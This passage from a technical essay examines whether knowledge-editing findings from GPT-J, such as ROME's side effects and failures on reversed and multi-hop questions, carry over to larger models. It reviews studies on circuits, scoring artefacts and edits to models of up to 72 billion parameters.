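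Nearly all of ROME's improvement therefore comes between GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which differ in developer, training data and architecture as well as size. There is almost no improvement between GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 XL, the only pair from the same family. The confidence intervals are within about 0.01 of each score, but they cover only the choice of test cases, not how much another six-billion-parameter model would differ from GPT-J.

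These figures can't be reliably extrapolated to larger models. Each model is about four times the size of the one before. ROME's share rose by 0.03 with the first fourfold increase and by 0.25 with the second. If it kept rising by 0.25 each time, the side effects would disappear at around 100 billion parameters. If it rose by only 0.03 each time, that would take another 16 fourfold increases, resulting in a model far larger than anyone could build.

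Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues report preliminary evidence that specificity improves in larger models, but say that the improvement of the unedited models partly confounds this evidence. They consider it unclear whether the problems with ROME and MEMIT would disappear completely in extremely large models.

### Why mentioning the subject does so much damage

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, repeated this kind of test on GPT-J with 1,683 statements and added a second test, on a different property of the edited subject. For instance, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, the model may also give "New York" as the tower's colour. On this second test, the unedited model preferred the right answer over the edited one in 79.7 per cent of cases, compared with 11.9 per cent after a ROME edit and 17.4 per cent after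 a MEMIT edit.

They traced much of the damage to attention. The edit changes the vector at the last token of the subject's name, and some attention heads in the middle and upper layers then focus on that token far too strongly. To test this, they replaced the edited model's attention patterns in ten consecutive layers with those of the unedited model. The probability of the wrong answer fell by more than half, both for prompts about another property and for prompts about a neighbouring subject.

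To address this, Wang and colleagues penalise changes to the attention of the affected heads during editing. They report that this improves specificity on five models with 1.1 to 20 billion parameters, with almost no loss of efficacy. The problem therefore also occurs in models other than GPT-J.

Their figures are also a check on CounterFact+. When the edited statement preceded a question about a neighbour, GPT-J scored 62.0 per cent before editing and 30.6 per cent after a MEMIT edit, so it kept 0.49 of its score. On CounterFact+ it kept 0.63. The share GPT-J kept under MEMIT therefore differed by 0.14 between the two sets of statements, whereas GPT-2 XL and GPT-J differed by only about 0.02 under MEMIT on CounterFact+.

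### Questions that depend on an edited fact

If an edit changes a model's answer for who is the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, its answer for who is married to the prime minister should change too. In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built a test from such multi-hop questions, each requiring a chain of two to four facts. They edited one or more facts in the chain and checked whether the model gave the new final answer. A model passed if it correctly answered any of three wordings of the question.

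| Test (per cent) | GPT-J | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the edited facts, ROME | 88.3 | 99.7 |
| Recall of the edited facts, MEMIT | 96.2 | 95.8 |
| Multi-hop questions, unedited (old answers) | 40.5 | 30.2 |
| Multi-hop questions, ROME | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Multi-hop questions, MEMIT | 7.0 | 4.9 |
| Multi-hop with written reasoning, unedited (old answers) | 39.5 | 36.1 |
| Multi-hop with written reasoning, ROME | 19.9 | 12.1 |
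| Multi-hop with written reasoning, MEMIT | 11.8 | 6.7 |

The models recalled nearly all the edited facts but rarely used them to answer longer questions. Writing out their reasoning helped, especially with ROME, probably because the models then name the intermediate subjects in their own text, and the edit takes effect once the right name appears. That would fit Thibodeau's results, but it does not explain why most of the answers were still wrong.

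Vicuna-7B is about the same size as GPT-J, so the table doesn't show the effect of scale. Zhong and colleagues also report results for a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but with a method that stores the new facts in an external memory instead of changing the weights. The model breaks the question into parts and checks each answer against the memory. With written reasoning, GPT-J scored 38.9 per cent, Vicuna-7B 38.7 and GPT-3.5 52.1. When the memory held the edits for 3,000 questions at once, the scores were 14.2, 10.0 and 30.9. The stronger model made better use of new facts in text, which is weak evidence about how it would use new facts in its weights.

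Later methods have improved weight edits only modestly. *K-Edit* (2025) reports 14.5 per cent accuracy on GPT-J for multi-hop questions without written reasoning, and treats the unedited model's 43.4 per cent as a rough upper limit. On Llama 3 8B, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a 9.4 per cent relative gain over the best earlier method, on 200 questions. Its method edits the requested fact together with the other changed facts in the chain, so the editor has to know which facts those are.

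### Ripple effects by model size

A reader of Thibodeau's post objected that the task is underspecified. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, something has to happen to whatever stood on its new site, and it isn't clear how far the changes should go. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) avoids much of this difficulty by testing only facts within two steps of the edit, with hand-written rules to determine what follows from it. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

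| Test | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is a sibling of Carminowe |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
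| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8 per cent in every setting, perhaps because an alias often shares words with the original name. Accuracy on the other tests was generally lower. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, it averaged 26.5 per cent for logical generalisation and about 38 per cent for each kind of composition. Compositionality II prompts describe the subject without naming it, as Thibodeau's prompts about Darrieux and Bezos do, so edits sometimes work on prompts of this kind.

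When ROME failed, the model usually gave a wrong or irrelevant answer or avoided the question. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures in each of three models, and the model repeated the old answer in only 20.5 to 27 per cent of them.

Cohen and colleagues also tested ROME on six models with 345 million to 20 billion parameters, and found that average accuracy rose with size. But the rise was uneven for randomly chosen facts, where ROME averaged 48.8 per cent on GPT-J, 48.7 on the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA and 58.3 on GPT-NeoX-20B.

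Cohen and colleagues did not test all these models on the same questions. For each model, they kept only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly before editing. For random facts, that left 34 per cent of the questions for GPT-J and 46 per cent for GPT-NeoX-20B. This filter sensibly avoids counting a model's earlier errors against an edit, but part of the difference between the models' results may come from the questions.

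Adding a single sentence to the prompt worked much better than editing the weights. When Cohen and colleagues asked models to imagine that a new fact was true, average accuracy on random facts was 82.5 per cent for LLaMA, 81.0 for GPT-NeoX-20B and 90.3 for a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters. On the other two sets of facts, LLaMA did as well as the GPT-3 model or better, despite being 25 times smaller. Size therefore only partly explains accuracy, even when the new fact is in the prompt.

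How a model stores facts may matter more. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) compares the gradients of pairs of facts, which are the directions in which training on each fact would move the weights. A change to one fact was more likely to affect the other when their gradients were more similar, even if the facts had no logical connection. For example, after an edit whose new answer was "Syria", a model tended to answer "Syria" to a question about language too.

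### Reversed questions at scale

Thibodeau's reversed prompts could be ambiguous. "The famous tower in Rome", for example, could describe several buildings. In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) used open questions only where the reversed relation has a single answer. For instance, after an edit that makes Paris the capital of England, the model should answer "Paris" when asked for England's capital. They used yes-or-no questions for other relations.

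In a test of nine editing methods on five models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, most edits failed when the question was reversed. After editing with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to 98.45 per cent of forward questions but only 0.88 per cent of reversed ones. With the prompt-based method IKE, the same model answered 51.78 per cent of the reversed questions correctly.

Xu and colleagues found that most methods did not raise the probability of the reversed answer at all, so strict scoring does not seem to be hiding partial successes here.

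Thibodeau wondered whether bidirectional models, which can use text on both sides of a gap, might behave differently. Diffusion language models, a recent example, fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that they can still fail on reversed questions, because an update tied to the key for one side of a fact may not take effect when the prompt starts from the other side. The paper's remedy is to install keys for both sides.

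Edits can carry over to the reversed fact in some models without such help. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) trained models from scratch on artificial networks of related facts. Some of these models developed a bilinear structure in their internal vectors, which means, roughly, that one matrix per relation links subjects to objects. Edits to those models also changed the reversed fact and others that depended on it, while edits to models without the structure did not. A frontier model might therefore respond to the same edit differently from GPT-J if it represents relations differently, but these experiments do not show that a larger model trained on ordinary text would develop this structure.

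## The argument from sudden change to doubt about transfer

Hase and colleagues cite phase changes under prompting as a reason for caution about larger models, but they do not say how a change in a model's responses to prompts would affect an edit to its weights. One possible reconstruction of the full argument follows.

1. As models grow, some of their responses to prompts change suddenly.
2. Researchers judge an edit by the edited model's responses to prompts.
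3. A sudden change in responses may reflect a change in the internal mechanism that the edit acts on.
4. GPT-J is smaller than the models in which some of these changes appear.

Editing results from GPT-J are therefore weak evidence about frontier models.

The argument is a reason to treat editing results from small models as weaker evidence about larger ones. It doesn't imply that edits will fail in larger models, since a change of mechanism could also make them work better.

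### Five things that might transfer

A GPT-J result can hold for larger models in one respect and fail in another, so it matters what is supposed to transfer.

| What might transfer | Example from GPT-J | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The method, after retuning | ROME's formula gives a working edit once someone has chosen a layer and collected statistics | A larger model may recall facts through a different mechanism (premise 3) |
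| The settings | ROME edits layer 5, and MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 | The same mechanism may lie in different layers (premise 3, in a mild form) |
| The ranking of methods | ROME has a higher combined score than finetuning | The ranking depends on the test prompts (premise 2), and larger models may respond to them differently (premise 1) |
| The failures | Edits rarely carry over to reversed or multi-hop questions | Larger models may make different use of prompts and of their own written reasoning (premise 1) |
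| The explanation | Feedforward blocks at the subject's last token store facts as keys and values | The larger model may store facts in another way (premise 3) |

Premise 4 matters for every row, since without it GPT-J would already show the changes in question.

The argument adds little to what researchers already knew about two of the rows. The best settings differed between GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, although nobody had reported a phase change between them, and researchers disputed the explanation even for GPT-J. The retuned method has the best record, because Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert thousands of facts into both models.

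A simple formula shows why the same doubt matters more for some rows than for others. Let s be the probability that the relevant mechanism works the same way in the larger model. Let h be the probability that the finding holds if it does, and b the probability that it holds anyway if it doesn't. Then

P(finding holds) = s·h + (1 − s)·b

In this example, h is always 0.9. For a retuned method, b might be as high as 0.6, because the editor can try many layers and keep whichever works. For a fixed setting, b might be 0.1. If s falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the probability falls from 0.87 to 0.75 for the method and from 0.82 to 0.50 for the setting. These numbers are invented, but b will generally be higher for anything the editor can adjust.

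### Which responses to prompts matter for an edit

Many of the sudden gains have no obvious connection to edited facts. For example, a model can learn to add three-digit numbers without changing how it recalls where the Eiffel Tower is.

The experiments with reversed labels are more relevant, because the largest models followed the prompt even when it contradicted associations they had learned in training. An edit changes a learned association. If a larger model gives more weight to its prompt, a single sentence there saying that the tower is in Paris might override the edit.

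Written reasoning helped edited models with multi-hop questions, and it could help larger models more. A larger model that reasons more accurately might mention the edited subject more often in its intermediate steps, and so apply the edit to more questions.

In both cases the score changes with model size even though the weights store the edited fact in the same way. A sudden change in how models use prompts could therefore affect the known failures even if the mechanism that the edit acts on stays the same.

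Researchers judge edits by the model's responses to prompts, from which they compute efficacy, generalisation and specificity. But Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues point out in *Long-form evaluation of model editing* that evaluations cover only the next few tokens after the prompt. They designed a test for longer passages, which combines a machine-rated survey with a classifier that correlates well with human ratings. Its results had very little relationship with those of the earlier short tests. A ranking based on the next few tokens may therefore fail for longer answers, even from the same model.

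The choice of prompt can also reverse the ranking of editing methods. In experiments by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, ROME or MEMIT scored best on the ordinary specificity test in every model, but finetuning with a limit on weight changes scored best on CounterFact+. Which method came first depended much more on the one sentence that CounterFact+ adds to the prompt than on a 17-fold difference in model size.

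### Sudden changes in edit scores

If some jumps in ability come from the way researchers score answers, scoring could also produce apparent jumps in the success of edits. The standard efficacy test is all-or-nothing. Meng and colleagues also define a continuous measure, efficacy magnitude, which is the average difference between the probabilities of the new and old answers after the edit, P(o\*) − P(o^c).

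In an invented series of five models, an edit always works in the same way and adds 3.8 to the log odds of the new answer against the old. Larger models have learned the original facts better, so the old answer starts with a larger lead. Within each model, this lead varies from fact to fact with a standard deviation of 0.25. The last column assumes that the probabilities of the two answers sum to 1.

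| Hypothetical model | Average lead of the old answer before the edit (log odds) | Edits that pass (per cent) | Efficacy magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 2.8 | 100 | 0.46 |
| Second | 3.3 | 98 | 0.24 |
| Third | 3.8 | 50 | 0.00 |
| Fourth | 4.3 | 2 | −0.24 |
| Largest | 4.8 | 0 | −0.46 |

The pass rate drops sharply between the second model and the fourth, while the magnitude falls in nearly equal steps. A researcher who saw only the pass rates might wrongly infer that the larger models store facts differently.

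The pass rate also gives little warning of a collapse. It drops by only two points between the first two models, although the magnitude almost halves. A small model's pass rate could therefore be near 100 per cent and still be close to collapse.

This is less likely for efficacy than for generalisation or specificity, because ROME's search for a new value makes the edit stronger when the lead is larger. The search does not include the reworded prompts used to test generalisation or the neighbouring subjects used to test specificity, so nothing in the method adjusts for a larger model's stronger associations on those prompts.

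Whether a jump like this matters depends on what is supposed to transfer. It limits the usefulness of the editing method for someone who needs the model to answer "Rome", because an edit that fails by a small margin has still failed. But it is no reason to abandon the GPT-J explanation of how models store facts.

### Whether mechanisms keep their form as models grow

Research on circuits offers more direct evidence about mechanisms. A circuit is a small set of components in a model, such as attention heads and feedforward blocks, that accounts for the model's performance on one task. To check a proposed circuit, researchers run the model on one prompt but replace the signals outside the circuit with signals from a second prompt that calls for a different answer. If the model still answers the first prompt correctly, the circuit is sufficient for the task.

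Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, compared circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. All the models had the same training data, and each had 154 saved copies from different points in training. The researchers used four simple tasks:

- completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary"
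- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name
- giving a war an end year later than its start year
- matching a verb to a singular or plural subject

For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

They examined the task with John and Mary most closely. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Other heads use this to steer attention away from "John". A last group then copies "Mary" to the output or lowers the probability of "John".

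Tigges and colleagues then measured how much each of these steps mattered in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They disabled the heads responsible for a step and divided the effect by the effect of disabling every component that could have influenced the same point. This share was generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that copy or suppress names. The larger models therefore used much the same algorithm, with small differences. For example, some of their circuits included heads that detect duplicate tokens, which the 160-million-parameter model's circuit lacked.

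Larger models also used more components for the same task. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.60 for pronouns, 0.72 for both names and verbs, and 0.90 for years.

Even within one model, the components doing a job could change during training while the algorithm stayed stable. One head in the 160-million-parameter model began copying names after about four billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which had helped the model continue sequences, lost that role late in training, just as a different head took it up.

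If factual recall behaves similarly, the explanation could transfer from GPT-J to a larger model while the settings do not. An editor would know what kind of component to look for, but would have to find it again in each model.

The study is weaker evidence about sudden change. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can learn, and every model except the smallest reached about the same performance. None of the tasks showed the kind of jump in performance with model size that the argument is about. The largest model whose circuits they studied has less than half as many parameters as GPT-J. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways, may well show different trends.

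The tasks also differ from recalling the facts that ROME edits. Choosing a pronoun is probably the closest, since the model has to know which gender usually goes with a name. The components of the pronoun circuit could change significantly even late in training, and the researchers compared the detailed algorithm across model sizes only for the task with John and Mary. For factual recall, the main evidence that models of different sizes work similarly is still the causal traces in models of up to 20 billion parameters.

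### A sudden gain with a partly known mechanism

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a task that does show a jump. They looked at how DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla answers MMLU's multiple-choice questions. They scored three sizes of the model in two ways, by the letter of the correct option and by its text. Each prompt contained five worked examples, and guessing would give a score of about 25 per cent.

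| Chinchilla model | Accuracy by letter (per cent) | Accuracy by text (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25 | 27 |
| 7 billion | 26 | 32 |
| 70 billion | 68 | 65 |

The seven-billion-parameter model had some of the knowledge but could not use it to choose the letter of the correct option. Lieberum and colleagues confirmed this with an artificial test that required no knowledge, only choosing the option that contained a given random token. Only the largest model did better than chance.

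They then looked for the components that raise the probability of the right letter in the largest model. Of its 5,200 attention heads and feedforward blocks, 45 accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive direct effect. The researchers inserted the outputs of these 45 components from one prompt into a run on another prompt with a different correct letter. This was enough to recover most of the model's accuracy on the first prompt.

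The most informative components were heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copy it. Other heads pass them information from the text of the correct option.

This mechanism is separate from the one that ROME edits. ROME acts at the subject's name, while the letter-copying heads act at the end of the prompt, once the model has identified the right option. A model could therefore learn to answer with letters, and jump from 26 to 68 per cent on a benchmark, without storing facts any differently. For the same reason, an edit tested by multiple choice might seem to fail in the seven-billion-parameter model and succeed in the larger one.

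However, letter-copying can't explain the whole difference between the two models. Accuracy by text also rose from 32 to 65 per cent, so something else improved. It could be the amount of stored knowledge, the way the model retrieves it, or both. Results from only three model sizes don't show whether the improvement was sudden.

Lieberum and colleagues' tools carried over to a large model, but their explanation of how it finds the correct letter held up less well. They compressed the information that the heads use for this from 128 dimensions to three, with no loss of performance on ordinary questions. They suspected that these three dimensions encode an option's position in the list, but when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers as labels, the full model did poorly and the heads seemed not to contribute.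 They conclude that the heads use both an option's position in the list and the particular letters.

Neither study found a mechanism that changed form between a small model and a large one. Tigges and colleagues compared several sizes on tasks without a jump, and Lieberum and colleagues analysed a task with a jump in a single large model. Premise 3 therefore remains plausible but has little direct support for factual recall. A better test would trace and edit the same facts in smaller and larger models of one family, with sizes on both sides of a jump on a task that involves recall.

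### Differences other than size

GPT-J is close in size to the Chinchilla model that failed to choose letters, which seems to support premise 4. But Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the skill appeared only at 70 billion parameters because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, not because the task is inherently hard for a neural network. A smaller model trained on more such questions might learn it too. Du and colleagues found that a six-billion-parameter model could pass the threshold on exam questions if it was trained on enough text.

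GPT-J may therefore not have gone through a sudden change that a newer model of the same size has, because the two were trained differently. In that case, repeating an old editing experiment on a newer model with six to eight billion parameters would remove part of the doubt about transfer, and would cost far less than editing a very large model.

Models of similar size can also use the same kind of component differently. Earlier research on a small GPT-2 model found that certain heads that lower the probability of repeated words made the model worse at the task with John and Mary. Tigges and colleagues found that heads of this kind helped in Pythia, because they lowered the probability of the wrong name. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in training and architecture, so a difference between GPT-J and a frontier model may not be due to size.

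Size may not be enough to produce a behaviour either. In 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey reported that Claude models could sometimes notice when researchers had inserted a concept into their internal state. A forum post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, describes a test for the same ability in Meta's instruction-tuned model with 405 billion parameters, about 67 times as many as GPT-J. The model detected the insertion in none of 400 trials. Changing the layer or the strength of the insertion made no difference.

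According to the post, Claude Opus may be much larger than Meta's model, Anthropic may train its models differently after pretraining, or both. Its author leans weakly towards Anthropic's training at the scale of its largest models. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, so outsiders can't separate the effects of size and training. The same problem would arise with edits. If an edit worked in a very large open-weight model, that would remove some of the doubt about size, but a closed model of the same size could still respond differently because of its training.

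### Doubt without a phase change

A finding can also fail to transfer when everything changes gradually. On the ordinary specificity test in Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues' experiments, ROME's lead over limited finetuning shrank from 0.20 in GPT-2 medium to nothing in GPT-J. When they measured the average difference in probability between the right answer and the edited one, ROME scored higher in GPT-2 medium (0.03 against −0.02), but finetuning scored higher in GPT-J (0.07 against 0.05). Someone who used the GPT-2 medium results to choose the more specific method for GPT-J would have chosen the wrong one by this measure.

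The trend might continue, level off or reverse in larger models. Three sizes are too few to tell which, as with the CounterFact+ scores. Thibodeau suggests in *But is it really in Rome* that a trend could reverse if current models are in a "valley of confused abstraction", a range of ability in which their concepts match human ones poorly. In that case, edits could affect related words less and less sensibly up to some size and then more sensibly beyond it, without any sudden change.

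The case for doubt is therefore broader than the argument from sudden changes. Researchers have measured edits only over a limited range of model sizes, and they have no well-supported theory for predicting the results far outside it. Evidence of sudden changes adds to the doubt, because it makes a smooth trend within that range a less reliable guide to larger models. But even if every reported jump came from the scoring, researchers would still lack good grounds for assuming that GPT-J's results hold for frontier models.

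Some failures, however, have little to do with the model. Certain single edits with ROME, known as disabling edits, caused a model to collapse immediately. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli traced these collapses to irregularities in ROME's implementation. With their corrected version, r-ROME, they no longer observed collapse during long series of edits. Such a failure could recur in a model of any size edited with the old code, and correcting the code removes its cause.

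By contrast, edits fail on prompts that don't name the edited subject because the edit is tied to the key for the name. This failure should therefore transfer to any larger model that also looks up facts under the subject's name. Someone with access to the weights could check this before editing by comparing the key for "Danielle Darrieux" with the key for a description of her as the lead actress of one of her films. The spillover formula for ROME then gives the share of the edit that would reach the description.

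## Weight edits on models larger than GPT-J

Largely because of cost, most published tests of weight editing stop at models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are barely larger than GPT-J. A few experiments have edited models with up to 72 billion parameters, though mostly with methods other than ROME and MEMIT.

### The cost of editing a large model

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all need matrices of statistics about a model's keys before they can edit it. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that these matrices take so much memory and time that such methods are practically infeasible on much larger models.

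In GPT-J, the matrix C has 16,384 rows and columns, or about 268 million entries. At four bytes per entry, it takes up 1.1 gigabytes for each of the six layers that MEMIT edits. If a model's keys were twice as long, C would take up 4.3 gigabytes per layer. Inverting it would take about eight times as much computation, because the work grows with the cube of the key's length. AlphaEdit also needs the eigenvectors of a matrix of this size.

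These amounts are small compared with the weights of a 72-billion-parameter model, which fill 144 gigabytes at two bytes each. But collecting the keys and searching for a new value for every fact also take time. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, put the time for 10,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 2 7B at about 120 hours on a graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory, or 43 seconds per edit. If the time grew in proportion to model size, the same edits to a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 50 days. A model of that size would also not fit on the card. Yang and colleagues say that most editing methods are also hard to run in parallel.

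The barrier is therefore partly a matter of budget and software, and researchers have run AlphaEdit on Llama 3.3 70B despite it. But it affects what the evidence covers, because most GPT-J findings come from methods that need the matrices, and the methods easiest to use on large models avoid them.

### General ability in models of one family

The best-controlled comparison across sizes uses the Pythia models, which share their training data. Li and colleagues used ROME and MEMIT to make sequential edits to six of these models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and then tested them on four benchmarks of general ability.

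Performance declined more slowly in larger models after ROME edits, but the decline after MEMIT edits did not seem to depend on model size. Of these two sets of results, only those for ROME support Li and colleagues' conclusion that editing has fewer side effects in larger models.

The CounterFact+ scores showed a similar difference between the two methods, and neither experiment explains it. If a model starts near chance on a multiple-choice test, its score can't fall much further, which may hide some of the damage to the smallest Pythia models. This makes MEMIT's flat trend harder to interpret than ROME's improvement.

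The largest Pythia model has only twice as many parameters as GPT-J. Training also mattered when Li and colleagues edited two versions of Llama 2 7B. The instruction-tuned version lost its general ability more slowly than the base version, especially when edited with MEMIT.

### Finetuning at 72 billion parameters

The largest model in these experiments is Qwen2.5-72B, twelve times the size of GPT-J. Yang and colleagues edited it by finetuning, the method that badly damaged neighbouring facts in GPT-J.

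They argue that editing researchers had been finetuning in an unusual way. Standard editing code trains the model on one fact until the model has learned it, then moves on to the next and never returns. Ordinary finetuning goes through all the facts several times in small batches.

Yang and colleagues edited 1,000 facts, in five groups, into Llama 3 8B to compare editing one fact at a time with making repeated passes over the facts. With one fact at a time, final efficacy was 96 per cent for the last group but only 51 per cent for the first, because later edits had overwritten earlier ones. With repeated passes, it was at least 97 per cent for every group. Training in batches also reduced the damage to general ability.

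They combined these changes with training only some of the weights, usually a single feedforward matrix in one layer. For Qwen2.5, they found a good layer in the seven-billion-parameter model by trying every layer. That search would have been impractical in the larger models, so they tried both the same layer number (6, counting from zero) and the same relative depth. Layer 6 is the seventh of 28 layers in the small model, which corresponds to the twentieth of 80 in the largest (80 × 7/28 = 20).

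The test facts came from ZsRE, a set of factual questions whose true answers researchers had replaced with false ones. The models had to generate their answers freely. With 1,000 facts, efficacy was at least 98.6 per cent at every size, whichever shortcut Yang and colleagues used.

Generalisation fell from 83.4 per cent at 7 billion parameters to about 78 per cent at 14 billion, and was no higher than 70 per cent at 32 and 72 billion. Only efficacy and general ability were stable across these sizes, although Yang and colleagues describe performance as stable. Part of the fall may come from the choice of layer, since they didn't search for the best one in the larger models.

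They then taught Qwen2.5-72B 100,000 facts.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-72B before | After 100,000 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy (per cent) | – | 99.8 |
| Generalisation (per cent) | – | 57.6 |
| General ability (average of five tests) | 64.8 | 62.5 |

The five tests include exam questions, translation and maths word problems. A loss of 2.3 points is small for so many false facts, and the experiment is good evidence that weight changes can store that many in a model of this size.

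Yang and colleagues measured general ability instead of specificity, so their result doesn't show whether the model also changed its answers about neighbouring subjects. Specificity was the measure on which plain finetuning did poorly in GPT-J. The method also needs all the facts together, so when a new one arrives, Yang and colleagues propose adding it to the collection and finetuning again. This is practical if the editor has kept the earlier facts, but it is an easier task than adding facts one by one without returning to the old ones.

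### A mixture-of-experts model

Yang and colleagues also edited a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B. A layer in this model has many feedforward blocks, and they edited the shared expert, which processes every token.

After 1,000 edits, efficacy was 96.3 per cent and generalisation 40.7 per cent. General ability fell from 47.1 to 45.6. The facts came from a different dataset, so the generalisation score isn't comparable with those for the dense Qwen models.

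Editing can therefore work without choosing among the experts, at least in a model with a shared expert. But this model uses only about 2.7 billion parameters per token, fewer than half as many as GPT-J, so although the result is evidence about architecture, it isn't much evidence about the trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts models of 2026.

### Methods that did worse in a larger model

Other methods lost more efficacy as models grew. Yang and colleagues tested two of the strongest alternatives, RLEdit and UltraEdit, on Qwen2.5-14B. RLEdit trains a second network to predict the weight changes, and UltraEdit calculates them directly with linear algebra.

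With edits to the same layer numbers in a model twice the size of the seven-billion-parameter one, RLEdit's efficacy fell from 37.3 to 8.9 per cent and UltraEdit's from 44.1 to 12.5 per cent. With edits to layers at the same relative depth, they scored 30.5 and 34.2 per cent. Most of the drop therefore came from the choice of layers rather than the larger model size.

*One for All* (2025) reports tests on Llama 3 70B with a method called OnceEdit, which leaves the large model's weights as they are. OnceEdit finetunes a much smaller model, TinyLlama, on the new facts and runs it alongside the large one. For each question, the small model also produces a number α between 0 and 1. Training pushes α towards 1 for questions about edited facts and towards 0 for others. The method then blends the two models' next-token probabilities:

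blended probability = α × small model's probability + (1 − α) × large model's probability

The two models divide text into tokens differently, so the method first converts both sets of probabilities into a common form. It then searches for probabilities over the large model's own tokens that match the blend's top choice.

The table compares results within each model family. The models generated their answers freely in all the tests. The Qwen rows use layers at the same relative depth.

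| Method and facts | Models | Efficacy (per cent) | Generalisation (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localised finetuning, 1,000 from ZsRE | Qwen2.5, 7B and 14B | 99.2 → 99.5 | 83.4 → 77.9 |
| RLEdit, 1,000 from ZsRE | Qwen2.5, 7B and 14B | 37.3 → 30.5 | 24.9 → 19.6 |
| UltraEdit, 1,000 from ZsRE | Qwen2.5, 7B and 14B | 44.1 → 34.2 | 19.0 → 22.3 |
| OnceEdit, 200 from ZsRE | Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 91 → 74 | 90 → 75 |
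| OnceEdit, 200 from CounterFact | Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 99 → 79 | 91 → 72 |

*One for All* presents these results as evidence that OnceEdit adapts quickly to new models, and its account of the test mentions no retuning for the 70-billion-parameter model. But the losses of 17 and 20 points are substantial. Specificity on CounterFact was also poor, at 16 per cent for the smaller model and 18 per cent for the larger.

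The larger model's confidence may explain part of the loss in efficacy. In a hypothetical case, α is 0.5 and the small model gives the new answer a probability of 0.9, which contributes 0.45 to the blend. The new answer ranks higher if the large model gives the old answer 0.80, which contributes 0.40, but not if the large model gives the old answer 0.95, which contributes 0.475. *One for All* describes a tendency for the large model to dominate such blends, and OnceEdit includes a step to counter it.

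OnceEdit doesn't edit the large model, so its lower score isn't evidence about how Llama 3 70B stores facts or whether ROME would work on it.

### Single ROME edits and the effect of scoring

In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) used ROME on models about twice the size of GPT-J. When they made one edit at a time, efficacy was 57.4 per cent in Llama 2 13B and 68.5 per cent in Qwen3-14B. Meng and colleagues had reported 99.9 per cent for GPT-J.

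The two groups measured efficacy differently. Meng and colleagues checked only whether the new answer was more probable than the old one. Ren and colleagues let the model write up to 50 tokens and had another language model judge whether the answer matched the new fact. The judge agreed with people on 96 per cent of 250 answers. Ren and colleagues also used ZsRE instead of CounterFact.

A stricter test can greatly lower scores even when the model stays the same, as Liu and colleagues found with MEMIT edits to GPT-J. The gap is larger for limited finetuning, which had an efficacy of 99.6 per cent in GPT-J on the probability test and 4.1 per cent in Llama 2 13B under free generation. Yang and colleagues point out that the usual code for this method trains the model only on the last token of the new answer, so the model may never produce the earlier tokens when it has to write the whole answer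 itself.

Smaller models scored in the same way are a better comparison for the ROME results.

| Model | Efficacy of single ROME edits (per cent) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 36.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 80 |

The two models with eight billion parameters have the lowest and highest scores, so the table shows no clear effect of size. Each of their scores is based on roughly 100 facts, but sampling error of a few points can't explain the 44-point gap between them.

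Training is a more likely cause. DeepSeek's model is a version of Llama trained to write out long reasoning before it answers, and this reasoning can undo an edit. In one case, Ren and colleagues edited the model to give Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model first gave Dagobert, then expressed doubt, called Eteocles a Frankish king and answered Clovis I, which was neither the edited answer nor the true one. In edited versions of GPT-J, by contrast, written reasoning had helped with multi-hop questions.

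These figures don't rule out that model size affects single ROME edits. A direct test would be to edit the same facts in GPT-J and a larger model and score both the same way.

### Collapse under many edits

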